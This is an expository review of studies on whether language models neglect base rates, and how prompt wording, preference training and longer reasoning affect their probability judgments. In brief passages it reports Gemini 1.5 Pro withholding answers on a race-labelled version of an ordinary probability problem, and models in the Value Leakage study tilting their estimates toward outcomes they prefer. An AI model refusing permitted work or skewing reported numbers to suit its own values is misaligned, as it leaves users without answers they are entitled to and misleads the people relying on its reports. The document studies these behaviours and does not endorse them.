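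The table gives the average answers to the computer-science description. Each model average comes from 300 runs. Li and Rui took the human averages from the original experiment and later replications. Those studies used base rates of 30% and 70%, so the correct factor for people is 5.44.

| | Answer at the low base rate | Answer at the high base rate | Factor by which the odds rise | Implied weight on the base rate (*d*) |
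|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 78% | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 1.18 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 76% | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 89% | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 77% | 84% | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 88% | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| People | 67% | 81% | 2.02 | 0.42 |

This is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. If GPT-4o's 74% was right when a quarter of the professors were computer scientists, it should have answered 96% when three quarters were. Five of the six models gave the base rate less weight than people do, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it about the same weight. The results were similar when Jason's description fitted the humanities, with GPT-4o putting the probability that he was a computer scientist at 24% under both base rates.

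The same models used the base rate almost perfectly when the description carried no information. Li and Rui modeled this version of Jason on Dick, the able and well-liked 30-year-old from the 1973 experiment. Four of the six models gave the correct answers, 25% and 75%, while people averaged 43% and 63%. So the models could identify and use the base rate, but it lost most of its influence when the description resembled a stereotype. This fits Bar-Hillel's account of human judgment, in which the information that seems more relevant dominates.

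GPT-4o used the base rate when Li and Rui changed one word of the question, asking it to "compute" a probability instead of "indicate" one. It worked through Bayes' rule step by step and answered 67% and 95%, a roughly tenfold difference in odds. Asking for a "posterior probability" had almost the same effect. For the humanities description, "compute" changed the two answers from 24% each to 8% and 41%.

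The change of wording corrected the neglect and made the answers consistent with each other. It is unknown whether the new answers are also more accurate, because both imply a likelihood ratio of about 6 for the computer-science description, a number that GPT-4o had to supply itself. If the true ratio is 2, the correct answers are 40% and 86%.

### When the problem gives no numbers

Li and Rui's third test resembles the one about Tom W. The model reads about Adam, a quiet American graduate student who likes plants, animals and puzzles. It estimates the probability that he studies agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate conversations, it estimates how many students each field has and how similar Adam is to a typical student in each. GPT-4o's average answers were:

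| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity to Adam (0 to 1) | Estimated probability for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 0.90 | 62% |
| Computer science | 13% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Business administration | 20% | 0.26 | 9% |

In all five models in this test, the probabilities rose with similarity and fell with the model's own estimates of how common the fields are. The correlation with similarity was at least 0.90, and the correlation with estimated field size was −0.88 or lower. The psychology students who judged Tom W. had produced the same pattern.

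The evidence for neglect is weaker here than in Jason's case. Li and Rui wrote the description to fit the smallest field, so some negative correlation was likely. A love of plants and animals is also evidence that someone studies agriculture or veterinary science. GPT-4o's 62% would be correct if the description were about 39 times as probable for a student of that field as for other students. That ratio seems high, but these data can't rule it out.

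Li and Rui argue that, by the models' own estimates, the description was nearly worthless as evidence, because the likelihood ratios they gave were mostly close to 1. But the models were asked how probable it was that the sketch was about Adam if he was enrolled in a given field, when the question should have been how common people like Adam are in that field. GPT-4o answered about 75% whether or not he studied agriculture, and it is unclear what that number means.

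Getting GPT-4o to calculate was also harder than in Jason's case. Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit instructions. Even when they named Bayes' rule and set out the notation, the model mentioned the rule but kept judging by resemblance. Only the last instruction, to estimate each quantity first and then combine them, made a large difference, lowering the model's estimate of the probability that Adam studied agricultural and veterinary science from 62% to 39%.

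When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of students were in the field, but while judging Adam it gave figures between 10% and 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a base rate of 3% leads to a probability of 13%, while a base rate of 20% leads to 56%. The model was now using a base rate, but a wrong one, perhaps because the description had already influenced the figure it gave.

### A conjecture about training

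Li and Rui suggest that *preference training* may be partly responsible for judgments by resemblance. In this kind of training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. For each pair, the training of the reward model minimizes

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

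where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss gets smaller as the gap between the two scores grows. Each comparison contains one preferred and one rejected answer, however common either kind is in general. Li and Rui think that this teaches a model to look for features that distinguish one class from another and to disregard how large the classes are. They attribute the models' skill at fully stated problems to the many worked exercises in mathematics on which developers also train them.

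Li and Rui present this as a conjecture. They trained no models to test it, and every model they used had already gone through preference training. The argument also depends on an analogy between two different things, how often people prefer a kind of answer and how many professors are computer scientists. A simpler explanation is that models learn from human writing, which is full of judgments by resemblance. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help to separate these explanations, since the conjecture predicts that the model's slope on problems like Jason's will fall.

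### Consistent probabilities

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with people on other rules of probability, using a set of political judgments that people had already made. They checked three rules: "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, "A or B" can't be less probable than A alone, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. GPT-5 followed the last rule almost perfectly. It sometimes broke the first two, but it never rated "A and B" as more probable than both A alone and B alone, which people sometimes do. Jhang, who cites the study, gives the violation rates as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

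GPT-5 was thus much more consistent than people, but a consistent reasoner can still neglect base rates completely. Someone who ignores the base rate in the screening problem and answers 90% for disease and 10% for health still follows the rule about opposites, because the two answers add up to 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues similarly distinguish probabilities that fit together from probabilities that are accurate, and they set out to test only whether probabilities fit together.

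### When using a base rate seems unfair

A model could also disregard a base rate because using it looks like prejudice. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments in which people reasoned about gender and occupation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Like people, the models came close to what Bayes' rule required given their own stated beliefs. In other experiments, the models rated the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned this way, and condemned that person more strongly than people had.

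The first result is limited evidence of whether the models use base rates, because in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurse performs surgery, whoever did must be the doctor, regardless of the base rate. A model that ignored how many doctors are men would have given the same answer.

The models' condemnation is more informative. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since one can accept that a statistic is accurate and still object to judging an individual by it, but the models were condemning reasoning like their own. A model that has learned to find such reasoning offensive might also ignore the base rate in its own answers, at least when the subject is gender or race. Vitali and Banaji did not find that models do this, so their results show only a norm that could lead models to ignore base rates.

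Li and Rui's data may show a fairness norm affecting models' answers. They wrote versions of the assault problem in which the witness reports the attacker's race or gender, and kept the numbers the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 86% of the time about height and 71% of the time about gender, but it gave no usable answers about race. It either declined to answer or failed to use the required format, and Li and Rui do not separate the two. The other four strong models were right every time on the race version, so any such norm affected the models unevenly. Researchers measuring neglect therefore have reason to avoid descriptions that involve a sensitive group, because a low slope could come from a rule about fairness rather than from resemblance.

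### Famous problems

The text that models learn from surely includes many discussions of the cab, engineer and Tom W. problems, so a correct answer to one of them may show only that the model has seen the solution. For example, the prompt for base-rate neglect in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) is almost word for word the Linda problem, whose solution is in many textbooks. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and the model must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The paper also mislabels the problem, which tests the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. The problem contains no base rate, so no answer to it could show base-rate neglect.

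Changing the story does not always prevent a model from recalling the answer. Li and Rui replaced the cabs with people of different heights but kept the 85%, 15% and 80%, so a model could still match the numbers to the original problem and repeat its answer, 41%. The uninformative description of Jason closely follows Dick's, and explanations of the experiment with Dick usually mention that the right answer is the base rate, so recall might account for some of the models' excellent results on Jason. Familiar wording can also cause errors. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová and colleagues (2024), who replaced the suggestive words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless strings and found that models made fewer errors.

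Jhang's own scenarios are a better test of skill because they are new and each has six correct answers, depending on the numbers. A model can't solve them by remembering 41%. It may well recognize the type of problem and apply a familiar method, but that counts as knowing how to solve such problems. The scenarios don't show whether the model would apply the method to a case that doesn't look like an exercise. In 2024 GPT-4o could do the calculation, but with Jason it did so only when the question contained a word like "compute".

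Testing a new description at two base rates protects better against memorized answers. A model that recalled one fixed answer would repeat it at both and so would appear to neglect the base rate, which means recall would hurt its results instead of helping them. This makes it unlikely that Li and Rui's models did poorly on stereotyped descriptions because they had seen the problem before, unless they were imitating the mistakes people make in the published experiments.

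### The missing test

No published study seems to have given the reasoning models of 2026 only a stereotyped description and a base rate. One of the closest studies, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drew on a large collection of problems that includes base-rate neglect. But it pooled those problems with others on anchoring (being pulled toward a number that was mentioned), sunk costs and preference for the status quo, so its average shift of 3 to 8 points can't be attributed to base rates. It also used three older models without reasoning.

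Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked current models for the probability of an everyday statement before and after they saw a new sentence that made it more or less likely. In all 15 model setups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the answers moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. However, the problems give no base rate, and nobody knows how far the answers should have moved.

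It is unknown whether GPT-6.1 Sol would treat Jason as GPT-4o did in 2024. It might do better, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps without being told to compute, and writing out the steps corrected GPT-4o's slope. But the model would still have to estimate how strong the evidence is in a description like Jason's, and a long chain of reasoning could exaggerate that strength. If the base rate is missing too, the model has to recall it, and GPT-4o's answers about Adam show that this figure can shift considerably when the prompt includes details of a case. Testing this would take only a few dozen new descriptions, each presented at two or more base rates, with reasoning switched on.

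## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

No published experiment seems to have varied both the base rate and how long a model reasons about a personality sketch. The evidence on whether longer reasoning worsens base-rate neglect therefore comes from related tasks, such as predicting grades or working out which of four buttons is biased. In these tasks, longer reasoning helped most when a model had independent pieces of evidence to combine. It did harm when the prompt contained tempting details or when the model had only its own first guess to work from. Overall, these experiments don't show that longer reasoning generally increases or removes bias.

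### Predicting grades from lifestyle data

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of longer reasoning leading models away from a sensible judgment. The researchers asked nine reasoning models to predict the grades of 500 students from a public dataset, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each student, the models received a few facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. In the real data, study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, and several of the other facts had little or no connection with them.

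Gema and colleagues asked models for different amounts of reasoning. With Claude and the open-weight models (which anyone can download), they combined a token limit with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". With OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Claude Opus 4 already gave slightly too much weight to the wrong facts without reasoning. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and they became less accurate.

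Among the other models, longer reasoning also clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and hurt DeepSeek R1 to some extent. It helped Qwen3-32B, and the remaining four models showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues then let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question, and compared answers that followed shorter reasoning with those that followed longer reasoning. Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini now did clearly worse when they reasoned for longer. The instruction to think hard may therefore have caused part of the original effect, perhaps by implying that the obvious answer was wrong.

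Worked examples largely corrected the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse for all but o3-mini. Claude Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely at every reasoning budget. In their reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students in the examples and used those students' grades to guide their predictions.

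Gema and colleagues describe the failure as a shift from "reasonable priors" to misleading correlations. The prior here is a belief about which fact matters most, not a population frequency. A base rate in this task would be something like the share of all students who score above 8, which the prompt without examples did not give. Hours of study, like hours of sleep, are a case-specific cue. The experiment therefore shows a model moving weight from a good cue to poor ones, but it does not show what happens to the weight on a base rate.

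The worked examples are also hard to interpret in these terms, because they showed both which facts go with high grades and what grades are typical. The second is close to a base rate. Gema and colleagues scored predictions by their distance from the true grade, so either kind of information could have reduced the errors. The correlations with study hours show that the examples helped the models choose the right cue, but not how much of the improvement came from that.

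Another of their tasks is closer to the problem of useless details. The prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues read, models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Sometimes they considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

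Longer reasoning did not cause this harm on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added to the problems. Gema and colleagues built their own tasks to find failures, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Newer models have replaced all nine models they tested.

### How much reasoning a budget produces

These experiments work only if the model reasons for longer when asked. Kraishan (2026) checked this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* by recording the number of reasoning tokens used in each of 12,350 calls. Kraishan set four ceilings on reasoning tokens, and the table shows the average number each reasoning model used under each ceiling.

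| Model | Ceiling of 0 | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Raising the ceiling on reasoning from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens made Claude reason about 40% longer but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. The service that relayed Kraishan's requests converts a token ceiling into an effort level for OpenAI's models, and all three ceilings apparently led to the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and both often exceeded the ceiling. When it was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers went over it.

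Other studies have also found that a higher effort setting does not always make a model reason much longer. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models comply with American employment law, moving from low to high effort roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning tokens in one condition but raised Qwen3 235B's by only 11%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that, on a set of forced choices, Claude Opus 5 used no reasoning tokens at the two lowest effort levels and reasoned on only about a fifth of the prompts at the highest. Its choices barely changed between levels, but in most cases it had not reasoned at all.

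Ordinary users can tell less than researchers about a model's reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that they can't see how much the model reasoned or whether the reasoning contributed to the answer.

### Six biases, but not base-rate neglect

Kraishan's experiment is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether longer reasoning makes a model less biased. It used 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases:

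- *anchoring*, the pull of a number that the prompt happens to mention
- *framing*, a change of choice when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses
- *loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains
- *escalation of commitment*, sticking with a failing project because of what one has already put into it
- *availability*, judging something likely because examples come easily to mind
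- *confirmation bias*, favoring evidence for what one already believes

Base-rate neglect was not among them.

Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. A score of 0 means the detail had no effect. A positive score means the answer moved the way people's answers typically do, and a negative score means it moved the other way.

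Kraishan compared the four reasoning models with versions that did not reason, either the same model with reasoning switched off or a close relative. The reasoning models' scores were further from 0 by 0.031 on average, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.157). Kraishan also tested whether the models became less biased as they used more tokens, and none of the four reliably did. In one of two statistical tests, GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased as it used more tokens, but it never averaged more than about 225 tokens on any scenario, so this is a comparison between a little reasoning and none.

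The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most informative, because changing the ceiling changed how much it reasoned. Its bias rose by 0.003 for each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from no change. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that going from no reasoning to about 620 tokens is unlikely to have reduced its bias by more than about 0.03. Kraishan's average scores for the other three families are between 0.24 and 0.30, so any benefit the experiment missed was probably small. The result covers only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and a model working on a hard problem may use many thousands.

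Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly appeared in the same direction as in people. An irrelevant number pulled the answers of all seven models toward it by 0.163 on average, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. The effect persisted at the highest amounts of reasoning. Framing reliably moved the models in the opposite direction from people. The other results were weaker, since five scenarios per bias are too few to tell a general tendency from the quirks of a particular scenario.

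Kraishan also added one line to the anchoring scenarios, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

These anchoring results don't necessarily apply to base rates, because a model should ignore an anchor but use a base rate. A model whose answers drift toward any number in the prompt may come closer to the base rate without reasoning correctly about it. If the prompt also contains a test's hit rate, the same tendency could pull the answer toward that number instead. The effect of restating the numbers is also hard to predict. Restating them might help a model discount an irrelevant number, but correcting base-rate neglect requires giving the base rate more weight.

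### Evidence that longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helps models combine evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) devised a game for *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* in which a player faces four buttons, each of which lights up red or green. One button lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three light up red 50% of the time. The player tries the buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to say which one is biased toward red.

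Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one, or odds of 1 to 3. A red light from button A is 1.8 times as probable if A is biased as it is if A is not, and a green light is 0.2 times as probable, so each result multiplies A's odds by one of those factors. Three reds in a row from A raise its probability from 25% to 66%, and a single green then lowers it to 28%. To do well, a player has to keep track of every result, including those that count against the button that currently seems most likely.

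Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort in a game where players try buttons to find the biased one. They separated losses caused by trying uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. High effort reduced losses from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. At high effort, several models drew conclusions at least as well as the 46 people who completed the same game. After 15 rounds, given the results GPT-5 had seen, the button it picked had an average probability of being the biased one of 52% at low effort and 80% at high effort.

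The game has some bearing on base-rate neglect because Bayes' rule applies again in each round, with the belief from the previous round as the prior. Guiomar and colleagues described how players updated their beliefs by fitting a statistical model with a memory setting. For a forgetful player, the setting works like a weight below 1 on the log of the prior odds, the same *d* that measures base-rate neglect. A stubborn player instead gives early results too much weight. At high reasoning effort, most models moved closer to the correct setting, whether they had started out forgetful or stubborn. The fitted values are uncertain for models that chose almost at random, but the trend suggests that longer reasoning can improve how a model weighs its earlier beliefs.

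This experiment doesn't show that models weigh a population's base rate better. All four buttons were equally likely at the start, so ignoring the starting probabilities would not have hurt a player's performance. The results were also independent of one another, so it was correct to count each one separately, which is rarely true of the details in a personality sketch.

Writing out intermediate steps can also make judgments less sensitive to irrelevant text. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models 11 questions about an effect with two possible causes. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other cause becomes less likely, because there is less left for it to explain. Psychologists call this inference *explaining away*. People do too little of it, and most models did more than people. Adding irrelevant sentences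 weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to think step by step largely restored it.

The improvement in stability is encouraging, given the dilution effect that useless details have on people's judgments, but nobody can say whether the answers also became more accurate. The prompts did not state how common the causes were or how strongly they acted, so the questions had no correct numerical answers. Dettki and colleagues also report only a comparison of direct answers with step-by-step ones, although the paper's full title mentions "varying compute budgets". Their results therefore do not show whether 8,000 tokens of reasoning would give steadier answers than 1,000.

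### When a model builds on its first guess

Longer reasoning seems to help little when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. Most models were no more accurate when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed.

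Some models also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they guessed more often. On one set of questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered a share wrongly that was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort. Zhao and colleagues quote a case in which the model first suggests that a researcher received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invents supporting details and ends up "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong. They compare this to confirmation bias.

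Zhao and colleagues also located the point in the reasoning at which the wrong final answer first appeared. On average, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Because gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answer probably appeared later there, after about three times as many tokens. The lower percentage is better explained by the model spending much longer elaborating the answer once it had found it. Consistent with this, the wrong answer came up again more often in the longer reasoning.

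The same model, gpt-oss-20b, behaved differently in the button game. In one example from Guiomar and colleagues, the evidence favored button C at first and began to favor button A around the eleventh round. The model stuck with C at low effort but switched to A at high effort. This is only one game, but the contrast with the factual questions makes sense because the game kept producing new results that could overturn an early belief. In the factual questions, the only new material was what the model wrote itself.

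If a problem states the base rate, longer reasoning gives the model more chance to use it. If the model has to recall the base rate, such as how many students are in each field, more reasoning may only make it more confident in a poor estimate. Zhao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that reasoning alone can't add information about an arbitrary fact that the model never learned. Reasoning can still help with quantities the model can work out from other things it knows, including some base rates.

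Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, offer a possible explanation for why reasoning at length can strengthen a bias. They treat human thought as resembling a language model, in which each step continues from the steps before it. In their example, a supporter of gun control reads a table of crime figures, does the correct calculation, dislikes the result, decides that the calculation must be mistaken, and finds a reason to prefer a cruder comparison. A model might do the same with Jason, the professor whose description sounds like a computer scientist's. It might calculate a low probability, reject it as implausible, and generate reasons for a higher one. However, Leibo and colleagues are explaining human behavior, and their example illustrates the theory but provides no data.

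### Why long reasoning and wrong answers go together

Several studies have found that models reason longer when they get an answer wrong than when they get it right. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated items from a logic textbook into a formal language. Its typical failed attempt contained four to six times as much reasoning as its typical successful one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reports that models often used more tokens on legal questions they got wrong, and suggests they were overthinking.

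The simplest explanation for a link between long reasoning and wrong answers is that hard questions cause both. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss models tended to use more tokens on harder arithmetic problems at low, medium and high effort. If difficulty causes both, cutting the reasoning short would not improve the answers and could make them worse. Gema and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing short and long answers to the same question.

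A subtler problem is that two answers to the same question can differ in length because of how the reasoning began. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, demonstrate this in an experiment on whether models' values affect their estimates. They asked models for quantities that are hard to look up, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Half of the prompts swapped the two causes. A model that ignored the donations would give an estimate on the "good" side of the threshold half the time, but most models did so more often.

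For most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, but this doesn't show that reasoning for longer made them more objective. Betley and colleagues found that most models reasoned for longer, and tried more alternative estimates, when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold. The first estimate strongly predicted the last. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer was on the good side 92% of the time when it began there, compared with 48% when it began on the bad side.

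To see how much this can distort a comparison, suppose that Claude's reasoning was always short when it began on the good side and always long when it began on the bad side, and that length had no effect of its own. On the scale Betley and colleagues use, where 0 means that half the answers are on the good side and 1 means that all of them are, the short answers would have a bias of 0.84 and the long ones a bias of −0.04. Long reasoning would wrongly appear to remove the bias completely.

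With base rates, the same process could make longer reasoning look either better or worse than it is. If a description sounds exactly like an engineer, a model whose first estimate that the person is one is 7% may keep reasoning because that seems implausible, while a model that starts at 80% stops. The long answers would then tend to be the ones that began near the base rate, and longer reasoning would seem to improve the use of base rates. If a first estimate of 80% leads models to reconsider instead, many of the long answers will have begun by neglecting the base rate, and longer reasoning will seem to cause neglect.

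A researcher can avoid this by assigning the effort level and comparing all the answers given at one level with all those given at another. When Betley and colleagues did so, higher effort reduced the bias, both in the donation task and in one where models had to pick at random between two leisure activities. Longer reasoning therefore seems to have helped in these tasks, which simply comparing short and long answers could not have shown. But in every model, the final answer was more biased than the first estimate in the reasoning. A model's estimates can drift toward its preferred answer as it reasons, even if its final answers are less biased at high effort than at low.

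Comparisons of assigned effort levels in recent models also give mixed results. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models on questions that require working out a physical mechanism from images. Moving from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied with the kind of apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on one kind and fell from 70% to 50% on another, although there were only ten examples of each. One explanation the paper offers is that, with more effort, a model attends to more details but doesn't necessarily interpret them correctly.

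### One fact counted five times

Focusing more on details could lead a model to count the same fact several times, as in the earlier example of five details that all restated one trait. None of the experiments above shows that models make this mistake, so the calculation below only illustrates a possible mechanism.

Suppose that 5% of small firms fail within a year, and a report on one firm mentions late invoices, an unpaid supplier, an overdrawn account, delayed wages and a missed loan payment. Each of these facts, taken alone, is 1.5 times as probable for a firm that will fail as for one that won't. If the five facts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 7.6, and the probability of failure rises from 5% to 29%. But if all five are signs of the same temporary shortage of cash, the last four add nothing to the first, and the correct answer is 7%.

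The table shows what happens if the five facts really amount to a single piece of evidence and a model counts it several times.

| Times counted | Combined likelihood ratio | Answer at a 5% base rate | Answer at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.5 | 7% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 15% | 46% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 29% | 65% |

The mistake is entirely in the strength given to the evidence. In every row, the odds at a base rate of 20% are 4.75 times the odds at 5%, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Strictly speaking, then, this is not base-rate neglect, though it looks like it because the answer is far above the base rate and the details seem to have outweighed it. An instruction to pay more attention to the base rate would not address the cause. Asking whether the details have a common explanation would help more.

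Longer reasoning could make double counting more or less likely. A longer chain may list more details, but it also leaves room to work out that late invoices and delayed wages both follow from a lack of cash. In real cases the details usually overlap only in part, so the correct answer is between 7% and 29% and may be hard to determine exactly.

### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would give models descriptions without stating how strongly each one counts as evidence, present each description at several base rates, and assign different effort levels while recording the reasoning tokens used. Existing studies have not combined these features. Kraishan varied and measured reasoning but had no base rates. Li and Rui varied the base rate in their test with Jason, but their models were not reasoning models. Guiomar and colleagues varied effort on problems that called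 for Bayes' rule, but all the possibilities were equally likely at the start.

The test should also include two versions of each description, one that gives a single relevant fact and another that restates it in several ways. This would separate the possible effects of longer reasoning, because each would leave a different pattern:

| If longer reasoning makes a model... | Weight on the base rate (*d*) | Effect of restating a fact |
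|---|---|---|
| do the full calculation | moves toward 1 | little or none |
| attend to the description and forget the base rate | falls toward 0 | uncertain |
| count the same fact several times | stays the same | pushes the answer further from the base rate |
| shade every answer toward 50% | falls toward 0 | little or none |

Two of the patterns involve a falling *d*, but problems that have the same correct answer and different base rates can tell them apart.

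The slope would show whether a model gives the base rate the right weight, but not whether its answers are accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers could take the descriptions from real records, such as the student data that Gema and colleagues used. They could ask the model for the probability that a student with certain habits is in the top tenth of the class, then compare its answer with the share of similar students who were in the top tenth.

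Such an experiment would take 9,600 calls, fewer than Kraishan made, if it used 40 new descriptions in two versions, three base rates, four effort levels and ten answers to each prompt. Adding descriptions matters more than repeating prompts, because Kraishan's five scenarios per bias left several results uncertain even after thousands of calls. The researchers would also need to check that the model used substantially more tokens at high effort than at low. If it used about 118 tokens at every level, as GPT-5.1 did, finding no difference between levels would not show whether longer reasoning has an effect.

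## Forecasts of real events

Forecasts of real events test whether a model can both find a base rate and use it. To predict whether a company will list its shares before March, a forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable, find out how often the company listed in time in those cases, and adjust for news about this company.

Models also can't answer from memory if the event takes place after their training. For example, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of a tournament that began after the models' training ended. Asking about past events and telling the model to ignore what it knows works badly. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournaments and other research, models can't reliably pretend not to know something, and articles that reveal the outcome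 often appear in their search results.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A score can't show what caused an error, though. Suppose that 5% of comparable companies list their shares in time, and that the news about this one has a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct forecast is about 10%. A model could arrive at 30% in several ways:

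| What the model did | Base rate it used | Weight on the base rate (*d*) | Likelihood ratio it gave the news | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 5% | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Neglected the base rate | 5% | 0.52 | 2 | 30% |
| Chose the wrong reference class | 17.6% | 1 | 2 | 30% |
| Exaggerated the news | 5% | 1 | 8.1 | 30% |

The last three forecasts get the same score whatever happens, but each calls for a different remedy.

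### Revising a forecast after news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) studied how models revise their forecasts when news arrives. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, and matched them with headlines from times when forecasters were discussing the questions, which gave 1,613 pairs. Each model forecast once as of the day the question opened and again as of the day of the headline, with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the model's revision with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. They preferred the crowd to the final outcome as a standard because one can't tell from an outcome what it was reasonable to believe beforehand.

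The study tested three small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and a counterpart of each without that training. All six are far weaker than current models. The table shows how often each model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged). Random guessing would match the crowd 33% of the time.

| Model family and size | No reasoning training, latest headline | Reasoning model, latest headline | Reasoning model, all headlines so far |
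|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen 7B | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but revise too little. These figures give little support to the claim about direction. Better evidence for it comes from a version in which the models only said whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. In that version, the Llama reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The scoring may also have exaggerated how little the models revised. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but any movement by the crowd, however small, counted as a change. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and the model stayed at 6, the model was marked wrong.

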